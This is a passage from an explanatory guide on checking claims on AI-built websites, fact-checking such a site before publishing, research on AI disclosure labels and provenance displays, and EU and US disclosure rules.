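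A search that finds no independent coverage is particularly easy to misread, because its significance depends on how often real organizations of that kind get coverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of fake newsrooms have no independent coverage, compared with 5% of real newsrooms with seven reporters. Finding nothing would be 19 times as likely for a fake newsroom as for a real one. But if 95% of fake clinics and 70% of real one-person clinics have no coverage, finding nothing is only about 1.4 times as likely for a fake clinic. For a small business, a phone call or a check of a professional register is a fairer test.

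Signs that AI wrote a page aren't a good reason to reject it. Many people can't identify AI-made work reliably, and a plumber who used AI to describe a real service may have described it correctly. A reader who can't confirm a page's claims should treat them as unconfirmed rather than false.

### A one-minute check and a fuller one

When little depends on the answer, a minute is enough:

- Search for the site's name in quotation marks, and skip any results from the site itself.
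- If a source you already know describes the publisher, let that guide you.
- If nothing useful comes up, search for the fact and take it from a publisher you know.

If the minute runs out, the fact may still be good enough for a conversation, but it isn't worth passing on as true.

Health advice deserves all six steps. NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age* reports that students became better at distinguishing credible scientific institutions from misleading sources when they learned to look for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus. For the grapefruit claim, the reader could check whether the site sells supplements, whether the named expert knows about medicines, and whether the page matches the drug's leaflet and a national health service's advice. Being a doctor isn't enough, since a heart surgeon lacks the relevant expertise to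 judge a skin cream. Even if a website does well on these checks, nobody should stop or change a prescribed drug because of it without asking a doctor or pharmacist.

When money is involved, the main danger is a site that imitates a real company, so confirming that the company exists isn't enough. A shopper can find the brand's official site separately and check whether it leads to the same address. A very recent domain registration date is also a stronger warning sign here, especially if the shop claims to have traded for decades. An investor should look up the firm in the financial regulator's register and call the number listed there, because fraudsters can copy a real firm's name and registration number onto their own site. If the seller says there is no time for this, the reader should not pay.

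## How to publish an AI-built site without misleading readers

A careful reader may need ten minutes to confirm one claim on an unfamiliar site. The author can spare them the effort by checking the claims before publishing and telling readers which ones they have checked. AI builders make this step easy to skip, and this procedure puts it back:

1. List every factual claim on the site, including those in charts, captions and the "about" page.
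2. Compare each one with a source that a person has opened.
3. Delete invented people, reviews and credentials.
4. Name who is responsible for the site.
5. State what someone has checked, and when.
6. Give readers a way to report errors.

### Applying the procedure

The volunteer whose AI tool made a website about her town's railway station will probably think of the timeline first. She could more easily miss the year in a photo caption, "since 1974" in the footer, or a promise on the contact form that someone will reply within a day. One sentence can also contain several claims. For example, "The station opened in 1863 and closed in 1962 after a flood" gives two dates and a cause. An AI model can draft a list of the claims, but she should still go through the site page by page, because it may miss what a picture implies.

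The second step is for a person to find and read each source the AI cited and confirm that it supports the claim. Until then, the reference shouldn't count as evidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a similar standard for human review. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. An article doesn't meet this standard if a second AI system edits it and a person then only corrects the grammar.

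Part of the volunteer's record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Claim in the draft | Where it appears | What she opened | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The station opened in 1863 | Timeline, home page, one caption | A newspaper report of the opening, from 1864 | Corrected all three places |
| It closed after a flood | Main text | Reports dating the flood two years after the closure | Deleted the cause |
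| It had 200 passengers a day | Statistics, chart | Nothing that gave a figure | Deleted the number and the chart |
| The platform had a glass roof | Generated picture | The society's photographs, which show no roof | Used a real photograph |
| The society began in 1974 | "About" page, footer | The minutes of its first meeting, in 1978 | Corrected both places |
| "Margaret, 81" met her husband there | Visitors' memories | The membership list, then members she asked | Deleted it and asked for real memories |

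Checking for invented people should be a separate step, because an AI model can add them without anyone intending it, as probably happened at News-USA Today. Portraits are especially risky because readers are unlikely to notice that a face is artificial. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people told generated faces from photographs no better than chance, and rated the generated ones as more trustworthy. The volunteer should also remove any award badges, partner logos and star ratings that she can't account for.

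Readers should be able to reach the person responsible for the site. For a small society, a full name and a working address are enough. The name of an AI tool is no substitute, because a tool can't be held responsible for a mistake.

A note about fact-checking should be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. "Fact-checked" alone could mean almost anything. A more useful note would be "Ana Reyes compared the dates and names on this page with local newspapers and the society's minutes in December 2026. The memories are as members told them, and we haven't checked them." If Reyes later asks the AI tool to shorten the text, the note no longer applies to the parts it rewrites. The Commission takes the same view of substantial AI changes made after an editor has approved an article. Changing the colour scheme doesn't affect the note unless the tool also rewrites the text.

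Finally, readers need an address where they can send corrections and someone will read them. The South Florida Standard promised to correct errors promptly, so such a promise alone is weak evidence of care. A dated list of corrections is better evidence, though a dishonest publisher could invent that too. Few readers may ever look at the list, but a reader who knows that a date is wrong still needs somewhere to send the right one.

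### How many errors to expect on a page

Suppose the station page has 40 claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the chance that the page has none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Someone using a tool that is right 95% of the time could therefore publish at least one error on about seven out of eight pages like this.

Checking only a sample of the claims can easily miss errors. If exactly two of the 40 claims are wrong, the chance that a random sample of ten includes neither is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%. The table gives the chances for larger samples.

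| Claims checked | Finds neither error | Finds one | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she catches nine out of ten, each claim still has a 0.5% chance of being wrong after a full check, and the page has about an 82% chance of being free of errors, compared with 13% without checking. The remaining chance of an error, about 18%, is a reason to keep the corrections address.

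Real errors probably aren't independent. A wrong opening date can be repeated in the timeline, a caption and the home page, and a model with little information about a small station may get most of its history wrong. Errors would then be concentrated on fewer pages. That makes a sample more useful, because finding one mistake is a good reason to check everything else, but finding none in a sample of ten is still a poor reason to stop checking.

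The easiest way to reduce errors is to publish fewer claims. If the volunteer cuts the page to the 15 facts that visitors need, the chance that it has no errors rises to 46% even before she checks any, and at five minutes each she can check them all in an hour and a quarter. She should start with the claims that could do the most harm. On her site these might be the directions to an old platform beside a working line, and on the physiotherapist's they would be the exercises.

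### Drafts that look like drafts

If an author wants to show people a site before the checking is done, the safest choice is to share it privately or publish only the pages that are ready. Otherwise, the design can show what is unfinished. The volunteer could write "we haven't found these yet" where the passenger numbers should go, or put "unconfirmed" beside a date. An AI builder tends to fill gaps, so she may have to put them back.

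Designers in other fields have long used a rough style to show that a plan can still change. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), Schumann and colleagues asked architects and architecture students about computer images of a building in different styles. Respondents tended to prefer the sketch-like image for presenting an early draft and the more exact images for a final presentation. These preferences don't show whether clients trust a sketch less.

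In *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization* (2012), Wood and colleagues tested charts that look hand-drawn. Their results suggest that people may engage more with a clearly sketchy chart and feel more positive about adding comments to it. But people also judged the sizes of sketchy shapes less accurately, and they disagreed a lot about how sketchy a shape was. A sketchy bar chart could therefore encourage readers to suggest corrections but make the numbers harder to read.

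Researchers have compared rough and polished website prototypes, but mainly to find out which reveals more usability problems. No one seems to have published an experiment on whether a draft-like style makes readers of a live website more careful about its claims. Such an experiment would need accurate and inaccurate versions of the same page, each in a draft-like and a polished style. Until someone runs it, a written note beside a doubtful claim is better than a sketch-like typeface, which readers might take for decoration.

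### What AI disclosure labels do

Readers can learn from an AI disclosure label that AI produced some or all of the content, but not whether anyone has checked it. A timeline that a volunteer has carefully corrected and a page that nobody has read could both truthfully carry the label "made with AI".

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that labeling content as AI-generated lowers trust in it, whether it is true or false. Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they would be to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Labeling a headline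 as false lowered them by 9.33 points.

In the second experiment, the label had an effect when participants received no explanation of it, or learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no detectable effect when they learned that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Much of the distrust seems to arise because people assume AI did all the work unless they are told otherwise.

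*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similarly small effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. An AI label at the end of an article about universal basic income lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale but didn't change support for the policy. In a survey on health information by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), 142 people trusted text labeled as written by a human professional more than text labeled as written by AI, regardless of who had really written it, even though they trusted the text AI had actually written more than the professionals' text.

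Labelling AI-generated images can both help and mislead readers. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people became better at rejecting false claims illustrated with labelled AI images. But they also became more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled, human-made images, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign of truth. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, describes the wider research as similarly mixed, with some studies finding that labels help counter misinformation and others finding that they reduce belief in true claims.

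### "Full Disclosure, Less Trust?"

Authors who use a label must choose how much detail to give. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, FAccT conference, 2026) compared no label, a one-line label and a one-paragraph label. The paragraph described what AI had done, stated that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute and excluded six who hadn't noticed or read a label, although instructed to read it. The other 34 each read 12 short articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written from mainstream news stories. Everyone read four articles without labels first, then one group saw one-line labels and the other saw detailed ones.

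| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed label lowered trust significantly only for lifestyle articles. The overall fall in subscriptions was just short of statistically significant, but the fall was significant for articles that AI had largely written. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed label, and many suggested a short label that links to more information.

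The order of the sessions may explain some of the rise in source-checking, which looks like the best result for labels. Participants had to spend a token to see a source and believed they had only a few, so they had a reason to save tokens during the first session, which was always the one without labels. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Participants also cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking.

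Prajod and colleagues didn't vary whether the articles were accurate, so their study can't show whether labels help readers tell good information from bad. The groups were also small, with 16 and 18 people if inferred from the percentages. The study is reasonable evidence that a short label need not reduce trust in a publisher much, but weak evidence that a long label always will.

Readers outside the laboratory are also divided over AI notices. Ten newsrooms added their own notices to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* reports that 42% of respondents were less likely to trust the story and 30% were more likely to.

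A long disclosure notice can also make a site seem more trustworthy than it is. AI can generate the phrase "human editors reviewed this" as easily as the rest of the page. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) warns that readers may scroll past a detailed disclosure and take its presence as proof of openness, in which case the disclosure works as a manipulative design.

A sensible label for the volunteer's page would be one line with a link to her record: "An AI tool drafted this page; Ana Reyes checked its dates and names." If she hasn't checked them, the line should make that clear, even if readers trust her less as a result. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested much fuller records of how and why people had used AI in images, with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Viewers used the records to judge the posts, but even when they thought well of a disclosure, they didn't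 always trust what the image showed. That is reasonable, because an image can be inaccurate even if its creator is honest about how it was made.

### The provenance-density experiment

Another approach is to show readers what supports the claims instead of who wrote them. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called "provenance density", a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support, for example "5 / 5", with the number of sources and their names.

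In one study, 81 people rated short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text with an AI label, one with a sidebar and one with neither.

| Display | False text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
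| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The sidebar made people much better at telling true texts from false ones, which they couldn't do without a signal. True text scored higher on average with the AI label than without it, so the averages don't show the penalty on accurate content that Zhang and colleagues describe.

Even that comparison is unreliable, because the displays appeared with different topics. The only true text without a signal was about quantum computing, while the true texts with an AI label were about silk and matcha. The only false text with the sidebar was about matcha. So some of the differences may come from how believable each topic seemed.

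The larger limitation is that the sidebar was always right. The researchers set it by hand to show full support for true texts and none for false ones, so participants who believed it were bound to do well. Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound. The experiment shows that people will follow such a display, which would be a problem if the display were wrong.

They also tested software that calculates the score automatically. For each claim, it searches the web and gives up to three results a weight:

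weight = reputation of the site × (share of the claim's capitalised words found in the result)³

Government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets have a reputation of 1, sites like Reddit have 0.1, and most others have 0.5. The software adds up the weights for each claim and combines them:

score = (1 − *P*) × tanh(⅕ × the sum, over all claims, of each claim's total weight to the power 1.2)

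The tanh function keeps the score below 1. *P* is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other when an AI model answers the same question five times, so inconsistent answers lower the score.

On 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, the score ranked an accurate answer above a false one about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The consistency check alone did slightly better, at 60%, but it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

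Someone could also game the score, because the formula adds up support without dividing by the number of claims. Suppose the volunteer's page had five famous facts about railways, each with three perfectly matching sources of the highest reputation. With *P* at 0, those five would bring the score above 0.99, even if the other 35 claims had no support. The software also matches only capitalised words, so a source that names the station but gives a different opening date could count as full support for the wrong date.

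Zhang and colleagues list other weaknesses, including imitation of trusted web addresses, vague claims, pages written to rank well in searches, and popular misconceptions that many sites repeat. A dishonest publisher wouldn't need to exploit any of these if the sidebar were part of their own site, because they could ask an AI builder for a box reading "40 / 40 claims verified". A display like this can help readers only if someone other than the publisher controls it and checks the claims well.

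The volunteer could still put a link to a scan of the 1864 newspaper beside the opening date, so that readers don't have to rely on her word or a score.

### Disclosure law in the EU and the US

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include public health, consumer safety and local politics. The physiotherapist's exercise page would probably count, so the clinic would have to review it properly or label it. Ordinary advertising and product descriptions don't count if they make no claims about things like health or safety.

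Readers must be able to see the label when they first see the text, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough. A publisher who relies on the review exception should make the responsible person's or organisation's contact details easy to find. Publishers must label deepfakes even after human review, and deepfakes can include realistic generated pictures of real places as well as people. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. The rules cover publishers outside the EU if they foresee people in the EU using the content. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

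Companies that make AI tools must also add marks that software can detect. Tools on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

The US has no general federal law requiring websites to label AI-written text. California's AI Transparency Act covers generated images, video and audio, and applies to the companies that provide the AI systems. Websites are still subject to rules against deception. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. A business that publishes testimonials from customers invented by its AI builder could therefore break the rule even if every page has an AI label.
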